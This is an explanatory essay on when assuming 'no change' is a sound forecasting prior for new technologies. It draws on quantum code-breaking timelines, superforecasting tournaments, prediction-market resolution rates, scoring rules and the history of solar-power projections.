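# Status-quo priors for new technologies: when "things will continue as before" is sound inference and when it is bias

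## What a status-quo prior is and why its use for new technologies is disputed

A status-quo prior is a forecaster's assumption, made before looking at the details of a case, that things will go on much as they have. Forecasters use it for elections, wars, prices and inventions, and it works well for most everyday questions. Its use for new technologies is disputed because they sometimes change the things forecasters assumed would stay the same.

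Will anyone, within ten years, build a quantum computer that can break the encryption now in common use? Quantum computers hold information in qubits, physical systems that obey quantum mechanics, and in theory a large enough one could do some calculations that are impractical for ordinary computers. One of these calculations would break RSA-2048, which protects much banking and software. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a number of up to 617 digits. No such machine exists, and in December 2026 the US National Security Agency was still treating it as a future threat, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

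A forecaster who starts from the status quo might reason that no code-breaking quantum computer has ever existed, and that many machines engineers promised came late or never. The forecaster would therefore start with a low probability, say 10%, and raise it only for good reasons. Specialists give higher figures. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed 26 of them for the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, and their estimates averaged between 28% and 49% for the next ten years, and between 51% and 70% for the next fifteen. Both 10% and 49% are reasonable. Which is more accurate depends on how much weight the machine's long absence deserves relative to what specialists know about its parts.

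### The terms

The 10% is a prior, the probability a forecaster gives a claim before weighing the evidence particular to the case. Priors usually come from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. A post on Econlib repeats an example from the book *Superforecasting*. Most people asked whether the Renzetti family owns a pet start with what they know about the family. A good forecaster first finds out what share of American households own a pet (about 62%) and adjusts from there.

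The set of comparable cases is called the reference class. It is easy to choose for the Renzettis. For the quantum computer, it could be all machines that specialists thought were ten years off, or only those with no known physical obstacle, and these two classes may well give different base rates.

A discontinuity is a jump far above the past trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. If quantum processors improved steadily for a decade and then one new machine delivered twenty years' worth of improvement at once, that would be a twenty-year discontinuity. The code-breaking machine could also arrive without a discontinuity, after a long run of ordinary improvements.

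Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project won a large geopolitical forecasting tournament partly by putting its best forecasters into elite teams. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 10% for the quantum computer scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if no machine arrives and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if one does. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some published scores use an older version that adds up the squared gaps over every possible answer. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports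 that, on that scale, the best superforecaster in the tournament's second year scored 0.14, compared with 0.53 for random guessing.

### The case for starting from continuity

People mostly ask forecasters about events in the news, which get there because somebody thinks they might happen, but most of them don't. The first rule in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, written by a contestant in the Good Judgment Project, is to favour the status quo, because vivid possibilities lead others to forecast change. One tournament question was whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the 2012 French presidential race before 10 April. Her party was complaining that it could not collect the endorsements it needed, which was real evidence that she might. But the party regularly complained of this, and the shortage had kept its candidate off the ballot only once, in 1981. The contestant stayed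 near the low prior and scored well.

In late October 2026, Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, described a new estimate by the quantum-computing firm of that name that 22,593 of its qubits could break RSA-2048 in three days. A week later, Farkas (2026) reported the estimate to general readers in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*. The headline is accurate as far as it goes, but it omits when anyone will have such a computer, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

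As *Long range subjective probability* recounts, experts in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political judgment had trouble beating plain extrapolation from base rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators in their own fields. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, went further and proposed one rule for all forecasting, which is to be conservative by staying consistent with what is already known. They found 105 papers with experimental comparisons relevant to their 28 guidelines and counted 102 as supporting them. This is weaker support for status-quo priors than it looks, because many of the guidelines concern other things, such as averaging several people's forecasts. They more directly address status-quo priors when they demand evidence from anyone who claims that the present is so different that history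 no longer applies. They cite investors in speculative bubbles, from tulip bulbs to dot-com shares, who believed that claim and lost money.

That demand is central to the case because anyone can call anything unprecedented. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and himself expects drastic change from AI, gives examples in *Forecasting transformative AI*, such as a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google or a pundit who says college will be obsolete in ten years. Such people can explain why this time is different, and nearly all of them are wrong. A forecaster who drops the prior whenever something is called unprecedented cannot tell the rare true claim from the rest. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* says that "Nothing is 100% 'unique'" and recommends looking for comparison cases even for an event like the search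 for one particular warlord.

### The case against

Critics accept most of this record but point to the kind of questions on which the forecasters earned it. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) are on the forecasters' side, but their *False Dichotomy Alert* gives the best statement of the problem. They explain that the tournament's sponsor, a US intelligence research agency, wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial and that would resolve soon, so question writers chose events they judged between 10% and 90% likely, such as the Assad government falling in 2013. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and his colleagues expect the benefit of such training and selection to shrink towards zero for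 rarer events, on which nobody had tested the method when they wrote. A later tournament asked about threats to humanity's survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists and superforecasters were still far apart on these threats, including AI, after four months of argument.

Forecasts in Tetlock's earlier study were also less accurate for more distant events, so results from one-year questions about governments may not apply to ten-year questions about machines nobody has built.

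A Brier score caps the penalty for any single miss at 1, but real losses have no such cap. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) argues that forecasts with a yes-or-no payoff are largely immune to rare, extreme events, while most real exposures are open-ended. A forecaster who always answers "no change" can therefore score well on yes-or-no questions and still be ruinous to rely on when losses are open-ended. The essayist Scott Alexander has imagined replacing such forecasters with a rock, since their answer never varies.

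Some critics add that the calm period the prior is based on may itself be unusual. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says of the present that "we just live on this rocket ship that took off five seconds ago". If he is right, the last few decades are a poor guide to what is normal.

This dispute is partly about when to sound an alarm, not only about probabilities. Tetlock and his co-authors draw a hypothetical curve, fitted roughly to superforecasters' skill, for someone who must decide when to warn of a threat. Catching half of the real threats means raising a false alarm on 16% of the harmless cases. Catching 84% raises that share to 50%, and catching 99% raises it to 90%. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which point on the curve to choose. The National Security Agency, for example, has set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for new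 equipment in national security systems, although no code-breaking computer is in sight. Someone who puts the probability of such a computer at 10% could support that deadline as readily as someone who puts it at 49%.

But critics still need some probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues reply that if no one may say one disaster story is less likely than another, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. The critics' argument seems sound to me to the extent that it shows a good score on near-term questions does not carry over to rare breaks from the status quo.

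 It does not show that some other starting point would have done better there.

### What is supposed to continue

"Things will go on as before" is incomplete as a forecast because it could mean that a number will stay at its current level or that it will keep changing at its current rate. Another question in the Good Judgment tournament was whether the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. By the summer of 2012 the count was rising by one or two thousand a day. The sensible status-quo forecast was that the rise would continue, and it was unreasonable to predict that the number would stay at its latest value. The total passed 250,000 six months early, when some contestants were still giving that outcome a 75% chance.

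When Armstrong and his co-authors drafted their rule, they began with the idea that being conservative means forecasting less change. They dropped it because existing knowledge sometimes supports forecasting a large change. They give the example of a poor country that has just removed big trade barriers, where cutting the growth forecast would not be conservative.

For quantum computers, "things will continue as before" can mean two different things. No code-breaking quantum computer has been built so far, but the processors that might one day become one have kept improving. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) described those processors as still far from the goal, but advancing, with no known fundamental barrier. Extending the absence implies that a code-breaking machine will never arrive, while extending the improvement implies that one eventually will,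 and the dispute is then about when. The same ambiguity arises with the world economy, which Karnofsky notes has grown by a few percent a year for some two centuries. Over the whole of history, however, growth has mostly sped up, so people who appeal to steady growth and people who appeal to acceleration are both extending the past.

### A starting point that evidence should move

A prior is the probability a forecaster starts with and should revise as evidence arrives. The size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a new machine a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, and a ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 9, or about 53%. Starting from 1%, a ratio of 10 raises the probability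 only to about 9%, so the choice of prior matters a lot when evidence is thin.

The estimate of 22,593 qubits probably deserves a modest likelihood ratio. It is a calculation about a machine that does not exist, made by a firm with an interest in the design, and such calculations would appear whether the machine takes eight years or thirty. A working processor with a few hundred such qubits, performing to specification, would be much stronger evidence.

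### The psychologists' "status quo bias"

Psychologists and economists use the similar term "status quo bias" for what Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, call "a preference for the current state". This preference affects people's choices, whereas a status-quo prior is an expectation about what will happen. A physicist who wants a working quantum computer can still put the chance of one at 10%.

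The term "status quo bias" comes from *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), which reports a questionnaire given to 486 economics students. In one version of an investment question, the student had inherited money and had to choose among four investments. In another, the student had inherited a portfolio, much of it already in one of the four, and could switch at no significant cost. Students favoured whichever option was presented as the existing arrangement. To illustrate the size of the effect, Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that two election candidates who would otherwise split the vote evenly would finish 59% to 41% if one were the incumbent. They found the same tendency in Harvard employees' choices of health plan and in professors' retirement savings.

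In that experiment, the label "existing" gave almost no information about which investment was better, so letting it influence the choice was a mistake. A status-quo prior is justified only because a long record of something persisting is evidence about whether it will continue to persist.

The two can still mix in one person's thinking. People who adjust from a starting value usually adjust too little, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that this may also affect forecasts of probability. They also extend the bias to scientists' beliefs. Over some 90 years, 17 observers saw the planet Uranus and dismissed it, because the prevailing view did not allow for a planet there. A low prior was reasonable at the start, since nobody in recorded history had discovered a new planet, but the observers went wrong in how they treated the sightings.

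Someone who has to make or judge a forecast about a new technology therefore has several things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Work out what the no-change forecast would be, and what a good score for it might conceal.
2. Say what is assumed to continue: a level, a trend or a longer pattern of growth.
3. Turn the record of the event not having happened into a probability.
4. Find out how often technological trends have broken.
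5. Discount the arrival dates that promoters and experts announce.
6. Decide whether the reasons for treating this case as an exception are ones that somebody could check.
7. Try the method on past technologies, and on forecasts of AI that have since come due.

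## Starting from no change, and what its good scores hide

The no-change forecast is that a quantity will keep its latest value, or that an event will not occur. It requires no expertise, yet experts in several fields have struggled to improve on it.

### Where no change is hard to beat

Exchange rates are the classic case. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading models, which explained a currency's value by factors such as money supplies, interest rates and national income. They fitted each model only to earlier data and forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound up to twelve months ahead. Although they gave the models the true later values of those factors, which no real forecaster could have had, the models did no better overall than a forecast that the rate would stay the same. That no-change forecast was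 itself often far off at twelve months.

The M competitions, forecasting contests named after their founder, Spyros Makridakis, run this kind of test on thousands of series at once. The organisers hold back the end of each series and ask entrants to forecast it. One of their standard benchmarks, Naïve2, forecasts no change apart from seasonal patterns, such as the usual rise in a shop's December sales. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that only one of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning was more accurate than Naïve2, and none beat a plain average of forecasts from standard statistical methods. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, beat that average by 9.4%.

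*M5 accuracy competition* reports on the next contest, in which entrants forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart. Only 7.5% of the teams beat the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the most weight to recent ones. A good method can therefore do better than forecasting that things will continue much as they have lately, but most attempts fail.

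Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers the widest range of subjects. According to Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, 284 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts made some 82,000 predictions. They barely outperformed chance. The statistical models that beat them forecast trends rather than no change. The two forecasts are the same where a trend is flat. Elsewhere, the experts' failure to beat simple extrapolation, which people often cite in support of "nothing ever happens", is more evidence against experts than for no change.

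### How often the answer is "No"

Prediction markets, where users trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, seem to offer a more direct measure. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, collected every trade on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, and found that 74% of the Yes/No questions settled by September 2026 had resolved No. Other samples give different rates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that, among the questions one benchmark drew from three sites, 11% of those from Polymarket resolved Yes, compared with 18% from the play-money market Manifold and 15% from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a Yes rate of about 30% for Metaculus as a whole.

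Part of this comes from how people write the questions. A platform asks who will win an election by opening a separate Yes/No market for each candidate. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, reconstructed 16,036 events of this type from their component markets, with two to ten outcomes each. If exactly one of ten outcomes can happen, nine of the ten markets will resolve No. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, counted an average of 4.13 markets per political event on Polymarket. If every event had four possible outcomes and exactly one happened, 75% of markets would resolve No. This can't be the whole explanation, because the median political event has a single market and some grouped questions can have several right answers.

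A "No" resolution also does not always mean that things stayed the same. In the group of markets on who would win the 2024 US presidential election, every contract except Donald Trump's resolved No, even though the White House changed parties.

One event can also become many questions, each with a different deadline. Polymarket listed "US strikes Iran by...?" with 63 different dates in 2026. If no strike had come, the no-change forecast would have been counted as correct 63 times. The strike came on 28 February, so the markets with earlier deadlines resolved No and the later ones Yes.

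The choice of threshold can reverse the pattern. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built two sets of questions about events after 1 March 2026. Of the 300 questions taken from Polymarket, 22% resolved Yes, compared with 63% of the 232 written by AI agents. Many of the agents' questions followed a template about whether a figure scheduled for release would be higher than a recent one, and in a growing economy such questions often resolve Yes if the status quo continues.

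In April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released Nothing Ever Happens, a trading program that buys only No shares on Polymarket. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports that it has lost money. A No share returns a dollar if the market resolves No, which Polymarket's own figure at the time put at 73.3% of markets, so someone who pays 75 cents a share loses nearly two cents on average. Crispin's program therefore buys only at 65 cents or less, but at those prices other traders see a fair chance that something will happen.

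It is hard to establish whether traders overrate unlikely outcomes in general, partly because the result depends on how markets are weighted and grouped. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated returns for buyers of contracts priced under ten cents. The buyers lost 6.3% when every market counted equally and 19.3% when results were weighted by money spent, although the second estimate is too noisy to exclude zero. When related markets were first pooled by event, the same purchases gained 4.1%.

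A 74% rate of No is also a poor reason to answer 0%. On a set of questions like Polymarket's, always answering 0% gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Always answering 26% gives 0.19.

### The rock

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people whose job is to notice exceptions but who stop looking for them. A security guard works in a building that robbers almost never visit. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but so would be a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. A futurist dismisses every promised upheaval, from flying cars to cryptocurrency, and gets the best Brier score of all, though a rock could do his job too.

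Alexander's more useful argument is that experts can create false confidence by repeating what a rule of thumb already implies. Suppose the rule makes it 99.9% likely that an invention will not change everything. Several experts then say it won't, apparently after studying it, and a listener raises the probability to 99.999%. This multiplies the odds by about 100, which is the likelihood ratio the listener has given the experts' agreement. If the experts were applying the same rule of thumb, they would have said this whether or not the invention was going to change everything. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener should have stayed at 99.9%. Someone judging a new technology should ask whether the sceptics studied the technology itself or only the record of earlier ones.

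The essay also describes a queen whose volcano has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting each year. She punishes advisers who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say it is safe, and after 500 years only the second kind are left. The chance of no eruption in that time is about 61%, so she probably could never have learned from the record of correct forecasts which advisers were watching the volcano.

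Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong*, on his blog thezvi, that he doubted the futurist would win. He argued that one of the strange things does occasionally happen, and a forecaster who gave every change a probability near zero then loses everything he had gained. Whether that is right depends on the scoring rule, as the next part shows. Mowshowitz also doubted the 99.9% figure, and market data support him, since even Polymarket's questions resolve Yes about a quarter of the time.

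He then pointed out that the futurist's rock, "nothing ever changes," is harder to follow than the guard's. It doesn't help with the question of whether any country of at least five million people will fall into dictatorship in the next ten years, because several have done so recently and a decade without one would itself be a change. A Polymarket contract shows a similar difficulty. It bundles a list of unlikely events and pays only if none of them happens within the year. Traders priced "Nothing" for 2026 at 56%, so they thought the chance of at least one event was close to even, although they considered each one improbable.

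Alexander suspects that laziness or social pressure explains the experts' behaviour, while Mowshowitz blames incentives, because the queen rewarded the advice she got. Zucker gives a real example from the Covid pandemic. In early February 2020, the journalist Kelsey Piper told her family to plan for quarantine, but she was more guarded in print because she did not want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials. Readers who took the calm press coverage as independent evidence were making the mistake Alexander describes.

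Mowshowitz's remaining objection is that the town may be right to follow the rock. If hurricane warnings come true 2% of the time and each one keeps the ships in port, the town may do better to ignore them. He grants that the calculation changes when the hurricane could kill everyone.

### One hundred questions, two changes

Suppose the no-change answer is wrong on two of 100 questions. The rock in its pure form gives every change a 0% chance. Its penalty is 0 on 98 questions and the full 1 on the other two, for an average of 0.0200. A more careful rock gives every change a 2% chance, which is exactly the base rate. Its penalty is 0.0004 on each of the 98 and 0.9604 on each of the two, for an average of 0.0196.

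Now suppose a forecaster can tell which questions deserve attention. He picks out ten that include both changes, gives each of those a 20% chance of change, and gives the other ninety 0%. His Brier score is 0.04 on each of the eight false alarms and 0.64 on each of the two changes, which averages 0.0160 over all one hundred questions. If he gives the same ten questions 50%, he scores 0.25 on each and averages 0.0250, which is worse than the 0.0200 he would get by giving every question 0%.

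| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% on every question | 0.0200 | no limit |
| 2% on every question | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 20% on ten questions that include both changes, 0% on the rest | 0.0160 | 0.050 |
| 50% on the same ten, 0% on the rest | 0.0250 | 0.069 |

*Lower is better in both columns.*

The forecaster who said 50% narrowed the field from a hundred questions to ten and found both changes, but he overstated the chances. If he gives each of the ten questions a probability p, his total penalty is 8p² + 2(1 − p)², which equals the pure rock's total of 2 when p is 40%. The true frequency among the ten was 20%, so he can exaggerate by a factor of two before his Brier score becomes worse than the rock's, which uses no information about the questions.

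Luck also affects the scores. Suppose each of the ten questions has a 20% chance of ending in change and the other ninety have none. About 11% of the time, nothing changes, and the forecaster who said 20% scores 0.0040, worse than the careful rock's 0.0004. About 27% of the time, exactly one question ends in change, and they tie at 0.0100. So a skilled, perfectly calibrated forecaster fails to beat the rock in more than a third of such sets. The queen's advisers faced the same problem, with far fewer eruptions to be scored on.

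The logarithmic score treats the rock differently. For each question, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a change occurs, the penalty is 3.9 for a forecaster who gave it a 2% probability, 6.9 for 0.1%, and 13.8 for one in a million. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a single change gives the pure rock, which always puts change at 0%, an infinite penalty that no later correct forecasts can offset. The Brier penalty for the same miss rises only from 0.96 at 2% to 1 at 0%.

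Mowshowitz wrote that the futurist would lose on both counts when a change came. He was right about the logarithmic score, but under the Brier score one miss in a hundred questions adds at most 0.01 to the average, so the futurist could survive several misses. The forecaster who said 50% did better than the careful rock by the logarithmic score (0.069 to 0.098, where lower is better), but not by the Brier score.

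The logarithmic score would also have given the skilled forecaster an infinitely bad score if a change had occurred in any of the ninety cases where he put the probability at zero. People who use it usually set a minimum probability, and Fan and colleagues set theirs at 0.5%. Whichever scoring rule is used, a forecaster gains almost nothing by rounding a small probability down to zero.

### What an average score can show

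Polymarket's prices are a real example of this arithmetic. In March 2025 the company reported an accuracy of 90.4% one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Three in four questions resolve No, so low prices account for most of that accuracy. Fan and colleagues therefore looked only at events that had happened. They found 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, dated each by the first report on the web, and checked the price of the most heavily traded contract a day earlier. Among the events that had a contract trading by then, the price was 50% or more for 56%. For military strikes the median price was 32%. The same check on 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates are known in advance, found a correct price every time.

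They also tested prices as warnings that an event would come within seven days. Of the 12,573 daily readings in their sample, 494 (3.9%) preceded such an event. A constant forecast of 3.9% would score 0.038 on that sample. Using the price of the contract with the nearest deadline at least a week away as the forecast would score 0.062, which is much worse. Yet those prices were informative, because given one day that preceded an event and one that did not, the price was higher on the first about 85% of the time. They scored badly because each price also included the chance of the event coming after the week was up but before the contract's deadline, which made it too high as a seven-day forecast.

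When Fan and colleagues combined the prices for all the deadlines, which removed most of that excess, the Brier score fell to 0.033. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose only from 85% to 88%. With the threshold set to catch half of the events, 26.5% of the warnings from the combined prices came true, nearly seven times the base rate. Even so, their Brier score was only 0.005 better than the rock's.

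An average Brier score on mostly uneventful questions is thus good at exposing people who overestimate the chance of change, but poor at identifying those who can see a change coming. A forecaster with a low average on such a set may be skilled or may simply predict no change every time. Telling which requires comparing the score with that of the base rate, so the no-change forecast deserves a place in any tournament, as it had in the 2022 one on existential risk. It also requires checking how many changes occurred, what probability the forecaster gave each one beforehand, and how many false alarms the forecaster raised. With only two changes in the set, even these details are weak evidence.

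Waiting for more changes is not always possible. Mowshowitz suggests that the queen could occasionally dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano and see which of her advisers report it.

Forecasting scores leave out the questions that nobody asked in time. Asterisk (2026), an analysis by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, argues that prediction markets are useful for monitoring known risks but do not detect new ones, because a story must be large before it attracts enough traders. Even when somebody does ask a question, it can have very few traders. In December 2021 the prediction market Kalshi had a contract on whether German Covid cases would exceed 35,000 in a given week. The contract was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes.

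## Choosing what is assumed to continue: a level, a trend or a pattern of growth

Suppose a country has 100 units of some technology, 25 of which were installed last year. How many it will have in ten years if things go on as before depends on what is assumed to continue. If the stock stays the same, it will have 100. If it keeps adding 25 a year, it will have 350. If the stock keeps growing by a third each year, as it did last year when it rose from 75 to 100, it will have about 1,776.

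Each answer holds one quantity constant (the stock, the yearly additions or the growth rate) and implies a large change in another. If the stock stays the same, installation stops tomorrow, apart from replacements. If 25 units are added every year, the growth rate drops from 33% to 8% by the tenth year. If the growth rate stays at 33%, installers fit 444 units in the tenth year, almost eighteen times last year's number. The choice matters less over a short horizon. The three forecasts for next year are 100, 125 and 133 units, which are close enough for many purposes.

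### How errors grow with the horizon

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a quantity in year t, so that equal steps in y are equal percentage changes, and let τ be the number of years ahead. The no-change forecast is

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t).

For a trend forecast, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

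Every year the logarithm moves by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. The forecast is then

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ,

where μ̂ is the average yearly change over the last m years. That average equals (y(t) − y(t−m))/m, so only the first and last figures in the window affect it, and one odd year at either end can bend the whole forecast.

Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Shocks pile up, because each one moves the point from which the next year starts, and after τ years they contribute K²τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also misjudged the drift a little and repeats the mistake every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

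K²(τ + τ²/m).

(K has to be estimated, and measuring the error against the estimate adds a factor of (m−1)/(m−3).) With five years of data and a ten-year horizon, the bracket comes to 30, and uncertainty about the drift accounts for two-thirds of it. With 33 years of data, the bracket comes to 13, and drift uncertainty accounts for less than a quarter. The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record.

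The same arithmetic shows when a forecaster should prefer no change. If the cost really does drift, the no-change forecast is exposed to the same shocks and also misses by μτ, so its expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². The trend forecast does better at any horizon when μ² is larger than K²/m, that is, when the record is longer than (K/μ)² years. Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules are a drift of 10% a year and a K of 15%, so three years of data are enough. For aluminium (2% and 8%) a forecaster needs more than sixteen years, and for crude oil (1% and 7%) about fifty. Shocks tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the record needed at long horizons. Exchange rates, for which economists struggled to beat the no-change forecast, are an extreme case of large shocks and little drift.

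Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the price and cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year, they used only the preceding few years' data to forecast up to twenty years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, so Farmer and Lafond extended the formula to allow for correlation between successive shocks. Forecasts based on more years of data had smaller errors, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable.

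Their sample makes trend forecasts look better than they should, though. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies those would be. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant. Those of coal, oil and gas are about what they were 140 years ago. For such technologies, the status-quo forecast is that cost will stay at its current level.

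### Damped trends and sudden breaks

Even among the improving technologies, progress more than about eleven years ahead was on average slightly slower than the trend forecast. One remedy is to damp the trend, which means multiplying each successive year's growth by a factor φ below 1:

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)μ̂.

With φ = 0.9, the country with 100 units has 540 after ten years, and its stock eventually levels off near 1,332. With φ = 0.8, it has 279 after ten years, fewer than if additions had stayed constant, so the choice of φ is a strong assumption. Damping is safer when the record is short, when the horizon runs past a decade, or when the quantity has a ceiling, as a market share or a score on an AI benchmark does. When the record is long and steady and the horizon is near, damping mostly throws away information.

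Jumps in a quantity cause a different problem. Many economic models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run average, or equilibrium. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that such models fail when the equilibrium shifts, because they keep correcting towards the old one. Some repairs bring the model close to a naive forecast, which is often hard to beat.

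Suppose a quantity stands at 100 for many years, then jumps to 150 and stays there. Every method misses the jump. The no-change forecast is right again the following year. The average of the last ten years gives 105 for that year and 110 for the next, and is wrong for nine years after the jump. Extending the average change over the last five years gives 160, which is ten too high, and the forecast stays ten too high until five years after the jump.

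A no-change forecast recovers quickly from a jump only if the new level lasts. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship, and a forecast that the next large ship would match it would have been too high for about forty years. A no-change forecast also keeps missing after a change in trend. If a quantity starts rising by ten a year, the forecast is ten too low every year until the rise stops. A forecast that repeats the latest yearly change misses only once, but it also carries every random fluctuation into the next forecast.

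### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, publishes scenarios for each source of power in its yearly World Energy Outlook. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, compares those scenarios with what happened. In the outlooks from 2002 to 2010, the world was to add between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in 2015, but it actually added 50 GW.

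The error came from the assumption, in the agency's New Policies Scenario, that yearly installations would stay at about the latest figure. The researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a graph, discussed in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, comparing each year's projection with later installations. Each new edition started from the new, higher figure and then went flat again. The agency was in effect repeating the forecast of 350 units every year, updating the starting point but not the slope.

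In the agency's defence, modellers call such figures projections to signal that they are not meant as forecasts, though many readers used them that way. pv magazine describes a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those for solar far too low. Total demand is huge and changes slowly, so assuming that it will go on much as before is usually right.

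Simply extending the growth rate would not have given the agency an accurate forecast either. At the end of 2010 the world had about 40 GW of solar power, including about 17 GW added that year. Continuing to add 17 GW a year would have given 295 GW by the end of 2025. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) gives the actual figure as 2,393 GW, about eight times as much. Way and colleagues put the average growth of solar output over three decades at 44% a year, and growth at that rate from 2010 would have given about 9,500 GW, four times the actual figure. Damping the growth trend by a factor of 0.95 a year gives roughly 1,650 GW, which is closer than either, though nobody in 2010 had a particular reason to choose 0.95.

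Solar costs were much easier to forecast than installations, but most modellers' projections were still far off. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a drop of about a quarter, while costs actually dropped by about four-fifths. A forecast published in 2010 that extended the historical relation between cost and cumulative production came far closer than any of these projections. Many of the modellers had also assumed minimum costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

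That relation between cost and cumulative production is called Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares it with a plain trend over time on many technologies and finds Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. However, they used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

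Farmer and Lafond's own forecast, which used only the time trend, can now be compared with later prices. It started from a module price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a downward drift of 10% a year, which implies about 30 cents in 2023 and 15 cents in 2030. Seventeen years of drift lower the logarithm of the price by 1.7, and the enlarged error formula, applied to their data, gives a standard deviation of about 1.03, so the chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 was about 5%. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical module price in 2023 at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, which is somewhat below the forecast after allowing for inflation. It is also well within the error band, which was wide. By 2030, one standard deviation either way runs from 5 to 42 cents.

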